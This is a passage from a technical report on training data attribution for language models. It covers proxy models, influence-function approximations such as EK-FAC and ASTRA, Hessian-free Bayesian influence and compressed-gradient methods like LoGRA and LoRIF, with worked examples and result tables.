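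They also prove that, at a small enough learning rate, a wide enough random feature model ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide one. Only the last layer of a random feature model is trained, so the proof does not cover language models, whose inner layers are trained too. The largest target model had a billion parameters, and every run made only one pass over its data.

The low-rate proxy works partly because it learns little. Wang and colleagues explain that its loss mainly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. That is useful for ranking whole corpora, but it may be a poor guide to documents that matter only after a model has learned something else, such as a proof that helps a model that already knows the notation.

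The criticism of fixed settings matters less to an auditor than to a developer choosing data. The auditor wants to know how a deployed model would have turned out without certain documents, so the natural comparison keeps its training settings unchanged. Sensitivity to settings is still a problem, because a proxy model rarely trains with the same settings as the large model. Lee and colleagues found that rankings of text blocks were barely preserved when the batch size or optimizer changed.

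### How the best mixture changes with the amount of text

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, kept the model fixed at 774 million parameters and changed only the amount of training text. They worked out one mixture of seven sources for a budget of 0.3 billion tokens and another for 1.2 billion. Each mixture gave the better model at its own budget. Wikipedia and scientific papers helped most at small budgets, but their returns then fell sharply, while Common Crawl, a broad collection of web pages, kept reducing the loss.

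One theory treats the loss as a sum of terms βN^(−γ), one for each data source, where N is the number of tokens from that source. When γ is large, most of the reduction in loss from a source comes from its early tokens. In the best mixture, an extra token from any source would reduce the loss by the same amount.

An invented case with two sources shows how far the mixture can move. Let the loss be 100/N for encyclopedia text plus 4/N^0.25 for web text, with N in millions of tokens. The best mixtures are:

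| Total tokens | Encyclopedia | Web | Web share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 100 million | 40 million | 28% |
| 2.6 billion | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 61% |
| 73 billion | 10 billion | 63 billion | 86% |

From each row to the next, the number of encyclopedia tokens grows 10-fold and the number of web tokens about 40-fold. *AutoScale* uses this regularity to predict the best mixture for a large token budget. It finds the best mixtures at two smaller budgets, then applies the same growth factors. On GPT-2 Large, the predicted mixture reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 28% faster than any competing mixture. The experiments stop at 10 billion tokens, and the theory assumes that the exponents stay constant beyond that.

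In the same example, an extra encyclopedia token and an extra web token are predicted to reduce the loss equally at 140 million training tokens. If a developer kept the 28% web share and trained on 73 billion tokens, an extra web token would reduce the loss about 110 times as much as an extra encyclopedia token. Even perfectly accurate scores from the small run would then badly overrate encyclopedia documents' influence on the large run.

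Khaddaj and colleagues' result is compatible with this. They compared corpora that differ enormously, so the corpus that is better for small models tends to be better for large ones too. Kang and colleagues compared two carefully tuned mixtures, and small differences between good mixtures are more likely to reverse between model sizes.

### Attribution scores computed on the wrong model

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether a small model's attribution scores predict a larger model's behaviour, but they report LDS results only for images. They ran TRAK on ResNet image classifiers that differ only in width, averaging over eight networks per width, and compared the scores with the behaviour of retrained versions of the widest network. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, the LDS was 0.21 with the widest network's own scores and no lower than 0.19 with scores from smaller networks,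 including some they describe as 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only when the network used for scoring was more than 1,000 times smaller than the widest one.

The LDS of a proxy's scores depends on how well the scores predict retrained versions of the proxy itself and on how closely the proxy's responses to changes in the data match the large model's. If the errors are unrelated, the LDS is roughly the product of these two quantities. A fall from 0.21 to 0.19 is therefore not enough to show strong influence transfer. A proxy with values of 0.21 and 0.9 gets an LDS of 0.19, but so does one with 0.38 and 0.5, whose influences match the large model's far less well. Scoring each proxy against its own retrained versions would distinguish the two cases, but Khaddaj and colleagues scored the proxies only against the widest network. They warn that better attribution methods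 might show a different trade-off between proxy size and accuracy.

A smaller experiment in the paper avoids this ambiguity by comparing the retrained networks directly. For four CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers trained a network of 0.7 million parameters and one of 45 million on many altered versions of the training set. In some versions they removed the images that TRAK had ranked highest for the test image, and in others they removed the most similar images or part of the same class. Across these changes, the two networks' confidence in the right answer rose and fell together linearly. However, four test images is a very small sample, and the altered training sets were still missing whole groups of images.

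The image experiments also hold the training set fixed while the network grows. Larger language models are usually trained on more text, and the *AutoScale* results suggest that this alone can change which documents matter.

For language models, Khaddaj and colleagues only compared TRAK scores across three model sizes and did not compute an LDS. The scores estimate a document's effect on a whole benchmark, not on a single query. The paper's examples of documents ranked most helpful for SQuAD include question-and-answer text at all three sizes, alongside pages with no obvious connection to the benchmark, such as advertisements and product listings.

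Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, did compute an LDS for language model proxies, on a small scale. They asked how an outsider could attribute a commercial model without access to its parameters. They calculated TRAK scores on various proxies and compared them with 50 retrained versions of the target model. The targets included ResNet-9, trained to tell cats from dogs, and GPT-2 on 4,656 chunks of Wikipedia text.

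| Target model | Proxy | Proxy parameters | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same network | 4.8 million | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Narrower ResNet-9 | 1.2 million | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | Tiny ResNet | 73,000 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 | Same network | 124 million | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2 | 3.7 million | 0.104 |

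For the image classifiers, the network's design mattered more than its size. ResNet-18 did worse than a proxy with 150 times fewer parameters, while a deepened ResNet-9 about the size of ResNet-18 reached an LDS of 0.28. A larger proxy also did worse for a six-layer music-generation model, where a nine-layer proxy scored 0.29 and a three-layer proxy scored 0.45. An outsider who doesn't know a frontier model's design might therefore choose a bad proxy without noticing. Access to the model's outputs does not help much. Zhang and colleagues trained proxies to imitate the target's outputs, which made the outputs more alike but hardly changed the LDS.

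Scores computed on GPT-2 before it was fine-tuned on the Wikipedia text gave an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.16 after fine-tuning. TRAK also scored above zero on image classifiers with random weights. Skipping training saves compute, but these results weaken the case for influence transfer. If a method scores about as well on a model that has not learned from the data, part of its accuracy must come from general properties of the examples and the architecture. Small and large models could then produce similar scores without having learned from the same documents.

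### Judging attribution by what it is good for

Selecting training data is a practical test of proxy scores that does not require an LDS. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies with 125 to 760 million parameters to compute TRAK scores for 80 million candidate chunks of text. They then trained the 760-million-parameter model on the chunks that scored best for a benchmark. With every proxy, the selected data gave much better results on SQuAD and LAMBADA than randomly selected data. The gain began to shrink only when the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the reference model's, roughly the level of the 350-million-parameter proxy.

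The factor-of-four limit is much tighter than the factor of 175 for whole corpora, perhaps because selection depends on how individual chunks rank. If it also held at frontier scale, a developer that wanted the full gain would have to score candidates on a model nearly as large as the one it planned to train.

Scoring also takes a lot of compute, because the method calculates a gradient for every candidate. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that scoring the 80 million chunks on one 760-million-parameter reference model takes about 38 times as much compute as training that model. Scoring them on a 125-million-parameter proxy still takes about six times as much compute as training the reference model. They used three models of each size, so selection with the smallest proxy took about as much compute as training the reference model 18 times.

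*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that the purpose of attribution should be to find properties of text that help a model learn, which developers can then use to choose new data. It calls for researchers to compare these criteria with filters that need less compute, such as classifiers, and to count the compute spent on attribution. In the example above, the method that needs less compute would get a budget equal to 18 extra training runs for trying out mixtures. The paper reports no experiments of its own, but it says its position would be refuted if criteria from attribution failed to beat those filters on a new corpus at equal total compute.

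Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC influence scores to find the sources of toxic text in a model of 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the corpus cut it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity by 21%. The researchers then targeted tokens instead of whole documents. They subtracted the influence that the same text had on harmless queries and penalized small clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of all tokens, during training. This cut toxicity four- to tenfold in models of up to a billion parameters, with fluency close to normal.

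The token scores came from the 160-million-parameter model and carried over to larger models. Matlin and colleagues point out that the larger models trained on the same text with the same tokens marked. The experiment does not show that the pattern behind the scores would work on a different corpus or beat a simple toxicity classifier.

Under this proposal, transfer would mean that a property found on a small model also improves a large model trained on other text. This is easier than influence transfer in that no document's score has to be right for the large model. It is also easier to test at scale, because a developer could compare two criteria with two large training runs, plus repeats to measure noise, which is far fewer runs than an LDS takes. But it is harder in that accurate attribution would still fail if a keyword filter did the same job with less compute.

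Matlin and colleagues accept that a useful criterion would not show that the attribution behind it was correct. A change in the data can help for a reason other than the one that motivated it, and a model may have nothing left to learn from a document that influenced it in the past. An encyclopedia entry on Canberra may be why a model can name Australia's capital, yet adding similar entries would improve the model very little. Someone who wants to pay the entry's publisher for its contribution, or to find out where a deployed model's false claim came from, needs to know the historical influence, which better results from the next training run would not verify.

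## Approximating the Hessian in larger models

If a small proxy is not good enough, an auditor has to score documents on the large model itself. Whether influence functions stay accurate at that scale depends partly on whether approximations of the inverse Hessian get worse as models grow.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters. Its full Hessian would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries and take up about 11 billion terabytes.

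Inverting the Hessian would be a problem even with unlimited memory. If a network's output depends only on the sum of two parameters, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. The curvature in that direction is zero, so inverting the Hessian means dividing by zero. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature is negative in some directions, which reverses the sign of those directions' contribution to an attribution score.

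Koh and Liang avoided storing the Hessian by using LiSSA, an algorithm that approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and one query gradient step by step. LiSSA can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query. Grosse and colleagues fitted one compact approximation per model and reused it for every query.

### From the Hessian to EK-FAC

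For one training text, the Hessian of the loss is a sum of two terms:

**H = JᵀCJ + Σⱼ eⱼBⱼ**

J contains the derivative of each of the model's raw output scores with respect to each parameter, and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to those scores. Bⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of output j, and eⱼ is the model's error on that output. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the first term, which never has negative curvature, and drops the second.

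The dropped term should shrink as a model's predictions improve. If "Canberra" follows a certain context 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.7, the error is −0.3 in 70% of cases and +0.7 in the other 30%, which averages to zero. The approximation is therefore less accurate for an undertrained model than for a well-trained one. Larger models usually predict text better, so size alone is no reason to expect a less accurate approximation.

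Gauss-Newton also treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. Grosse and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together, such as the formation of induction heads (circuits that copy a pattern from earlier in the text). They don't estimate how much this matters at any model size.

The next step, damping, adds a constant λ to every curvature so that none is zero. The two-parameter model from the start of this report illustrates the drawback. The query gradient is (1, 1), the curvatures are 4 and 0.5, and documents A, B and C have gradients (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 0).

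| Hessian | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Damping of 0.225 | 0.47 | 1.38 | −0.95 |
| Damping of 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.5 |
| No damping, off-diagonal entries of 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature, which here gives 0.225. That much damping lowers A's score by 5% and B's by 31%, because B acts along the flat direction. Heavy damping puts A ahead of B.

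Whether the damping rule does more harm in large models depends on how uneven their curvature is. *LoRIF* notes that studies of deep networks often find a few very steep directions and many nearly flat ones. If one direction in a thousand has a curvature of 1,000 and the rest have 0.1, the average is 1.1 and the rule sets the damping to a tenth of that, 0.11. This exceeds the curvature of nearly every direction and cuts their contributions by more than half.

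Even the damped Gauss-Newton matrix is too large to store, so K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) gives each layer its own block and sets every entry that links two layers to zero. This can produce wrong scores. In the last row of the table, the off-diagonal entries are 1 and the correct scores are −1, 3 and 2. If the two parameters were in different layers, a method with one block per layer would give the scores in the first row, which have the wrong sign for A and C. The interaction in this example is deliberately strong. For a network of L equal layers, the approximation keeps only 1/L of the matrix's entries, so it discards a larger share in deeper networks, but the error need not grow if most of the discarded entries are close to zero.

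K-FAC then compresses each block. The gradient of a weight is the product of the activation entering it and the gradient at the output it feeds, so the curvature linking two weights is an average of products of two activations and two output gradients. K-FAC assumes that activations and output gradients are independent, so it can average the activation products and the output-gradient products separately and store only those two matrices. For a GPT-2 small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the block has 5.6 × 10¹² entries and the two matrices have 10 million. Doubling the width multiplies the block's entries by 16 but the stored numbers by only four, so the summary becomes coarser relative to the block. It does not necessarily become less accurate, because the error depends on how far activations and output gradients are from independent.

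The eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC fixes part of this error. Suppose that, for a single weight, the squared activation and the squared output gradient are both 3 on half the tokens and both 1 on the other half. The true curvature is the average of 9 and 1, which is 5, but K-FAC multiplies the two separate averages and gets 4. If one is 3 whenever the other is 1, the true curvature is 3 and K-FAC still gives 4. EK-FAC measures the curvature directly along each of the directions that K-FAC finds, but those directions can still be wrong.

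The Hessian is harder to approximate in transformers because they apply the same weights at every position in a text. If the gradients at T positions are independent, the curvature grows in proportion to T, and if they are identical, it grows in proportion to T². For the 512-token sequences that Grosse and colleagues used, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. EK-FAC finds its directions as if the positions were independent, then measures the curvature along them with gradients summed over the whole sequence. This correction may miss correlations that don't align with those directions, and the resulting errors can be larger for longer sequences.

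Published results differ on how much the correction helps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports better influence estimates with it than with plain K-FAC, whereas *Under the Influence* reports no clear gain when working with compressed gradients.

### What damped influence functions estimate

Damping and Gauss-Newton change the question that an influence function answers. Bae and colleagues examined the mismatch between influence functions and retraining in 2022. As Grosse and colleagues summarize that work, it divided the error into five parts, and the three largest came from unfinished training and from the lack of a single best set of weights. Bae and colleagues then identified a quantity that the damped formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response. It describes how the finished weights θˢ would move to minimize

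**(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε·L(d; θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖²**

Dᵢ measures how far the predictions on training text i have moved from the finished model's predictions. For a language model, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities. ε is the extra weight on document d, and a negative ε corresponds to removing it. The last term, with damping constant λ, keeps the model's weights close to their original values.

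The first term of the proximal Bregman objective uses the finished model's own predictions instead of the real next tokens. When ε is zero, the finished weights therefore minimize the objective exactly, however early the developer stopped training. So the proximal Bregman response is well defined for a network that has not converged, whereas the classical influence function is not.

The proximal Bregman response describes only how a finished model would shift if its training objective put slightly less weight on predicting document A, with its other predictions held nearly fixed. Suppose that A, the encyclopedia entry on Canberra, appeared early in training and helped the model develop a general way of storing facts about capitals. A model trained without A might store such facts differently. Grosse and colleagues expect the proximal Bregman response to miss the formation of complex circuits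 and large reorganizations of what a model has learned. If larger models owe more of their behaviour to such changes, the damped formula could predict the effects of retraining less accurately as models grow, even if it were calculated perfectly.

### How Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC

Until 2023, the largest models that influence functions had been applied to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues then applied them to four language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They considered retraining a poor match for what influence functions estimate, and it would have taken too much compute, so they compared their scores with the proximal Bregman response.

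They first ran the comparison on small networks trained on tabular data and images, where they could calculate the response accurately. For each network they scored 500 random training examples and correlated the scores with the response, averaging over ten repetitions. They then repeated the test on the 810-million-parameter model with five queries, using many optimization steps to approximate the response. EK-FAC and LiSSA both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and, on the small networks, orders of magnitude faster. The paper shows the correlations in a chart, and its text gives only these comparisons.

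Matching LiSSA is weaker evidence of EK-FAC's accuracy than it seems, because both methods could be inaccurate along flat directions. LiSSA converges slowly in those directions, and stopping it early has the same effect as extra damping.

The choice of examples also limits the test. An auditor cares most about the few documents with the highest scores. Grosse and colleagues estimated that they had to scan about five million sequences to find enough highly influential ones for most queries. Only about one in 20 random samples of 500 would include any of the top 500 of those five million. The test therefore measures accuracy on ordinary documents, and a good result may not extend to the extreme scores an auditor would act on.

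Grosse and colleagues report no such comparison for the three larger models. The 52-billion-parameter model also needed a further approximation. EK-FAC needs much more memory than the weights it describes (5.25 times as much for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs), so they split each of a layer's two matrices into two blocks and dropped the entries linking the blocks. On the 810-million-parameter model, this split slightly lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC. They also found that compressing the query gradients barely changed the scores at 52 billion parameters, but that test only compares EK-FAC scores with and without compression.

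At scale, some top-ranked sequences got nearly all of their influence from a few tokens and often seemed unrelated to the query. The researchers left most of these sequences out of their examples and said it was still unclear whether they reflected real influence or errors in the algorithm.

Later work has applied EK-FAC to larger models than it was validated on. Ruis and colleagues used it on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters in *Under the Influence*. The strictest check, Vary and colleagues' comparison with retrained models, was done on GPT-2 small.

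### What a more accurate inverse adds

ASTRA, the algorithm in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, keeps the damped Gauss-Newton matrix but removes EK-FAC's errors. It starts from EK-FAC's answer and repeatedly corrects it, using the true matrix on small batches of data.

The two-parameter model shows why the starting point helps. Each round of an iterative method like LiSSA, with a step size of 0.2, cuts the error to a fifth of its previous size along the steep parameter but only to nine-tenths along the flat one. After ten rounds, the value along the flat parameter is still 35% too low, so document B scores 1.3 instead of 2. ASTRA divides each correction by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature, so the error shrinks at more similar rates along the two parameters. If EK-FAC had estimated the curvatures as 3 and 0.6, ten rounds with a step size of 0.5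 would leave an error below 1% along both.

In real networks, ASTRA needed a few hundred rounds per query. The researchers compared its predictions with actual retraining on fully connected networks trained on tabular data and small images, the image classifier ResNet-9, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised the LDS to 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, where an ensemble with ASTRA reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

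Someone who had validated EK-FAC only on fully connected networks would have overestimated its accuracy on ResNet-9, even without a change in scale. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in an image, so EK-FAC needs extra assumptions about how nearby positions are related. Transformers also share weights across positions, but the LDS of 0.46 on GPT-2 small suggests that EK-FAC works better on them.

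The same study restricted the calculation to directions above a chosen curvature on two datasets of small images. Leaving out the flat directions lowered the LDS considerably. Damping, early stopping and some forms of gradient compression weaken or remove these directions, so an approximation can reproduce the largest curvatures well and still give poor scores. *LoRIF* found that a limited number of steep directions was enough on GPT2-small. The two results are compatible, because LoRIF keeps the flat directions and treats them as equally flat.

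For undertrained networks, the ASTRA study also tested SOURCE, a 2024 method from Bae and colleagues. SOURCE divides a training run into a few segments, three in the original work, and assumes that the curvature and gradients stay constant within each. It then estimates how a document's effect in one segment carries through the later ones. SOURCE doesn't assume that training has converged, but it requires checkpoints from the run. ASTRA also improved SOURCE in most settings. However, none of the study's experiments varied the width or depth of a network while holding the rest fixed, and GPT-2 was the only language model.

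### Influence without a Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid using the Hessian. They randomly perturb the trained weights many times and record how the losses on the training documents and the query change. A document's Bayesian influence is the negative of the covariance between its loss and the query's loss, and the document counts as helpful if the two losses tend to rise and fall together.

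If the loss is quadratic with Hessian H, and the perturbed weights follow the distribution in which low-loss weights are more probable, the perturbations have covariance H⁻¹. To first order, each document's loss changes by the dot product of its gradient and the perturbation. The covariance of the changes for documents q and d is therefore ∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(d), which is the usual influence score, obtained without calculating H. Real losses are not exactly quadratic, and the sampled losses include higher-order effects that the formula leaves out. An extra penalty of strength γ keeps the samples close to the trained weights, much as damping does.

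Sampling removes the assumptions about layers and activations and works for any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron parts of their transformers, holding the attention weights fixed. Sampling can also be inaccurate. Kreer and colleagues note that its random walk may not reach the intended distribution in a neural network, because the usual convergence guarantees may not hold.

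They report that the method matches the best influence functions at predicting the results of retraining. On Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, they show pairs of tokens whose losses move together, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". These examples are plausible, but they show which tokens the finished model treats alike, and a model can treat two tokens alike without having learned either from the other.

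The results also depend on settings, including γ and a temperature that controls how far the samples spread. These settings partly define the influence being measured. Kreer and colleagues found the LDS stable across a wide range of settings, but they acknowledge that how to choose them is not rigorously understood. A developer could not use an LDS to check the chosen settings on a frontier model.

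Attributing a whole pretraining corpus also takes a lot of compute. Each random sample of the weights requires a forward pass over every document to be scored, and a forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a training step. Scoring the full corpus with 300 samples would therefore take about as much compute as 100 training runs. EK-FAC needs a gradient for each document, so scoring the corpus for a batch of queries takes about as much compute as one training run. Kreer and colleagues recommend their method for small numbers of queries and for token-level scores, where it avoids EK-FAC's fitting stage. That stage takes a lot of compute in wide networks because the amount grows with the cube of a layer's width.

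### Testing the approximation on the large model

None of these studies measures how EK-FAC's error changes with model size. Its Gauss-Newton approximation should become more accurate as predictions improve, but its other approximations discard more terms as models get deeper and sequences get longer. Results from small models therefore need to be checked on large ones, and checking the Hessian approximation does not require retraining.

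A developer could run ASTRA on the large model for a few queries until the answer stops changing, then compare the resulting document scores with those from EK-FAC. If each query took 200 rounds of a million tokens, and each round used as much compute as two ordinary gradient computations, one query would take the equivalent of 400 million training tokens, or 0.004% of a run on 10 trillion tokens. Repeating the comparison at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters would show whether EK-FAC approximates its target matrix less accurately as models grow.

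The batch size is the uncertain part of this estimate, because the flat directions matter most for accuracy and random batches may measure them poorly. Checking only whether the answer satisfies the equation would take less compute, but it could miss errors along flat directions, which barely affect the equation but can change a document's score a great deal.

Agreement between the two methods would also leave the rest of the formula untested. Both calculate the damped Gauss-Newton version of influence, so any gap between the proximal Bregman response and real retraining would affect both. Grosse and colleagues did not try to measure that gap, even on their smallest language model.

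## Compressed gradients and the tests used on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

EK-FAC recomputes every training gradient for each new batch of queries, which took 20 hours for 487 queries in the *LoRIF* experiments on GPT2-small. An auditor with new questions every day could avoid this repeated work by computing each gradient once and storing it. But at four bytes per number, the gradients of the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus on 3.8 million documents would fill about a million terabytes. Methods that store training gradients therefore compress them first, much more heavily on large models than on the small ones that researchers can retrain.

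### Compressing a gradient from two sides

LoGRA, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, compresses the gradient of each weight matrix separately. For a layer with I inputs and O outputs, it works as follows:

1. For each token of a document, the forward pass gives the I activations that enter the layer, and the backward pass gives the O gradients at its outputs. Multiplying every output gradient by every activation, and adding up the results over all tokens, would give the full gradient, with O × I entries.
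2. LoGRA doesn't form that matrix. It uses one fixed random matrix to compress the activations to I/f numbers and another to compress the output gradients to O/f numbers. The factor f sets the compression on each side.
3. It multiplies the two short lists and adds up the results over the tokens. The result is the same as if it had compressed the full gradient from both sides.
4. It stores this small matrix for every training document and builds a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian for the layer from the stored matrices.
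5. For a query, it compresses the gradient with the same random matrices, applies the inverse Hessian and takes the dot product with every stored gradient.

The largest layers of GPT2-small have 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. With f = 8, LoGRA compresses the gradient of each of these layers from 2.4 million numbers to 96 × 384 = 36,864. Doing this with a single random matrix would require 87 billion entries, while LoGRA's two matrices have 1.25 million in total.

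Random projection roughly preserves dot products. When an ordinary random projection compresses two gradients of norm 1 to D numbers each, the error in their dot product is about 1/√D, however many entries the gradients originally had. The error is about 0.005 for D = 36,864 and 0.02 for D = 2,304.

Compression can distort the curvature more. In the two-parameter model from earlier, the curvatures are 4 and 0.5, the query gradient is (1, 1), and documents A, B and C have gradients (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 0). Suppose a projection keeps one number per gradient, the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The curvature in that direction is 2.25, the average of the two. The scores become 0.89 for A, 0.44 for B and −1.78 for C, compared with 0.5, 2 and −1 without compression. A now ranks above B, as it would with a plain dot product, because every score is divided by the same curvature.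 If the random direction had been (1, −1)/√2, the query gradient would have been projected to zero and every document would have scored zero.

### How much of the gradient is left on a larger model

The LoRIF paper runs LoGRA on three models. For GPT2-small, it measures LoGRA's LDS by retraining five models on each of 100 random halves of the corpus. It does not retrain the other two, OLMo-3-7B (an open model with 7 billion parameters) and Apertus-70B.

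| Model | Factor f | Share of the gradient kept | Numbers kept in the largest layer | Numbers kept per document | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 8 | 1/64 | 36,864 | 1.3 million | 0.312 |
| GPT2-small | 16 | 1/256 | 9,216 | 330,000 | 0.214 |
| GPT2-small | 32 | 1/1,024 | 2,304 | 83,000 | 0.137 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 128 | 1/16,384 | 2,752 | 400,000 | not measured |
| Apertus-70B | 512 | 1/262,144 | 1,344 | 256,000 | not measured |

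The numbers kept per document follow from the reported storage, at two bytes per number, which matches the layer sizes of GPT2-small.

LoGRA's accuracy on GPT2-small falls by more than half between f = 8 and f = 32. Compared with the best GPT2-small run, the Apertus run keeps a share of the gradient that is 4,096 times smaller, but only five times fewer numbers per document. An auditor has to decide which of these measures matters to know which GPT2-small score is relevant.

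For plain dot products, the total count of numbers kept is what matters, since the projection error does not depend on the gradient's original size. By that count, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B fall within the range of the GPT2-small runs. But plain dot products are poor attribution scores, reaching an LDS of only 0.058 at f = 8 on GPT2-small, compared with 0.312 once LoGRA included the inverse Hessian. LoGRA estimates curvature one layer at a time, and the number of curvatures it can distinguish in a layer is at most the count of numbers it keeps there. The count per layer is therefore probably the better guide, and it puts OLMo-3-7B near the f = 32 setting and Apertus-70B below it.

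The share kept would matter if the gradients of a larger model spread over proportionally more directions. LoRIF compares how concentrated the projected gradients are in the three models, at roughly similar projected sizes. The top tenth of directions carried 42–49% of the total squared size in GPT2-small, 36–43% in OLMo-3-7B and 53–77% in Apertus-70B. These figures give no sign that gradients spread steadily as models grow, though the models also differ in architecture and data. The measurement also covers only the projected gradients, so it would miss any direction that the random matrices had already blended into others.

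So the LDS of 0.137 is a better starting point than 0.312 for guessing how accurate LoGRA was on the two large models. The guess is still uncertain because LoGRA had to rank 10 to 16 times as many documents for the large models, and nobody has measured how the LDS at a given number of dimensions changes between GPT2-small and a model of 7 billion parameters.

### Storing more dimensions in less space

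LoRIF is designed to make a smaller f practical. It applies LoGRA's projection with a smaller f, then compresses the result in two further ways.

LoRIF first replaces each projected gradient with a low-rank approximation. At f = 16, the projected gradient for each of the largest layers of OLMo-3-7B is a 688 × 256 matrix, or 176,128 numbers. LoRIF approximates it as the product of one column and one row, which takes 688 + 256 = 944 numbers. LoGRA at f = 128 stores 2,752 numbers for the same layer, and its projected space has 1/64 as many dimensions as LoRIF's. LoRIF's approximation works to some extent because a gradient is a sum of one such product per token, and the products for different tokens resemble one another.

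The Hessian for 176,128 dimensions would take up 124 gigabytes for that one layer. LoRIF finds the r directions vᵢ along which the projected training gradients g vary most, with total squared sizes σᵢ², and gives every remaining direction a curvature equal to the damping constant λ. The score is then

**score(q, d) = (1/λ)·(g_q · g_d) − Σᵢ σᵢ² / (λ(λ + σᵢ²)) · (g_q · vᵢ)(g_d · vᵢ)**

The first term weights every direction as if all were equally flat, and the sum corrects the total weight in each of the r steep directions to the correct value, 1/(λ + σᵢ²). LoRIF never has to build the large matrix.

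Results on GPT2-small show what each step does to accuracy:

| Method | f | Rank of the stored gradient | LDS | Storage for 232,585 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | none | none stored | 0.394 | 2 GiB |
| LoRIF without low-rank storage | 4 | full | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB |
| LoGRA | 8 | full | 0.312 | 575 GiB |
| LoGRA | 16 | full | 0.214 | 144 GiB |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB |

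With enough storage, projected gradients nearly match EK-FAC. The rank-1 version almost matches LoGRA at f = 16 with about a ninth of the storage, but it scores well below the best result. With the number of curvature directions held at 4,096, storing gradients at rank 1 lowered the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207.

LoRIF's runs on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B all use rank 1, with 256 or 512 curvature directions per layer, while its best GPT2-small score comes from rank 32 and 16,384 directions. Like LoGRA, LoRIF is therefore coarser on the large models than at its most accurate validated setting. However, the rank-1 approximation doesn't seem to lose more as models grow. It captures 30–38% of a projected gradient's squared size in GPT2-small, 31–39% in OLMo-3-7B and 55–74% in Apertus-70B.

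The leave-one-out test on GPT2-small, which took 2,550 training runs, also used rank 32. LoRIF's scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA. This is good evidence that compressed gradients can predict the effect of single documents, which is harder to measure than the effect of removing half the corpus. But the corpus had only 1,024 sequences, so each one made up about 0.1% of the training data, over 200 times its share of the full WikiText-103 corpus. The researchers also averaged each method's scores over 50 trained models, while an auditor usually has one. The confidence intervals (0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA) account for variation in the choice of queries but not in the choice of the 50 removed examples.

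Removing the 128 documents that LoRIF ranked highest for a query, about 0.06% of the full corpus, raised the retrained model's perplexity on that query by 0.87. Removing the top 1% raised it by 2.9. Removing the documents that LoGRA ranked highest had similar effects (0.90 and 2.8). Both methods seem to find influential documents, but the test covered only ten queries and did not include a comparison with removing random documents.

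### The tail-patch test

For the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, LoRIF uses the tail-patch test instead of the LDS. Chang and colleagues introduced this test in 2024 along with the attribution method TrackStar. The score is the rise in a query's probability after one extra training step on the documents that a method ranks highest for that query.

The queries were 1,000 prompts, each with the model's own response. The scores are percentages.

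| Model | Method | f | Tail-patch score | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Gradient dot product | 128 | 0.41 | 1,639 GiB |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 128 | 0.55 | 1,639 GiB |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 128 | 0.50 | 81 GiB |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 16 | 0.99 | 647 GiB |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 512 | 0.18 | 1,815 GiB |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 256 | 0.26 | 334 GiB |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 64 | 0.39 | 1,335 GiB |

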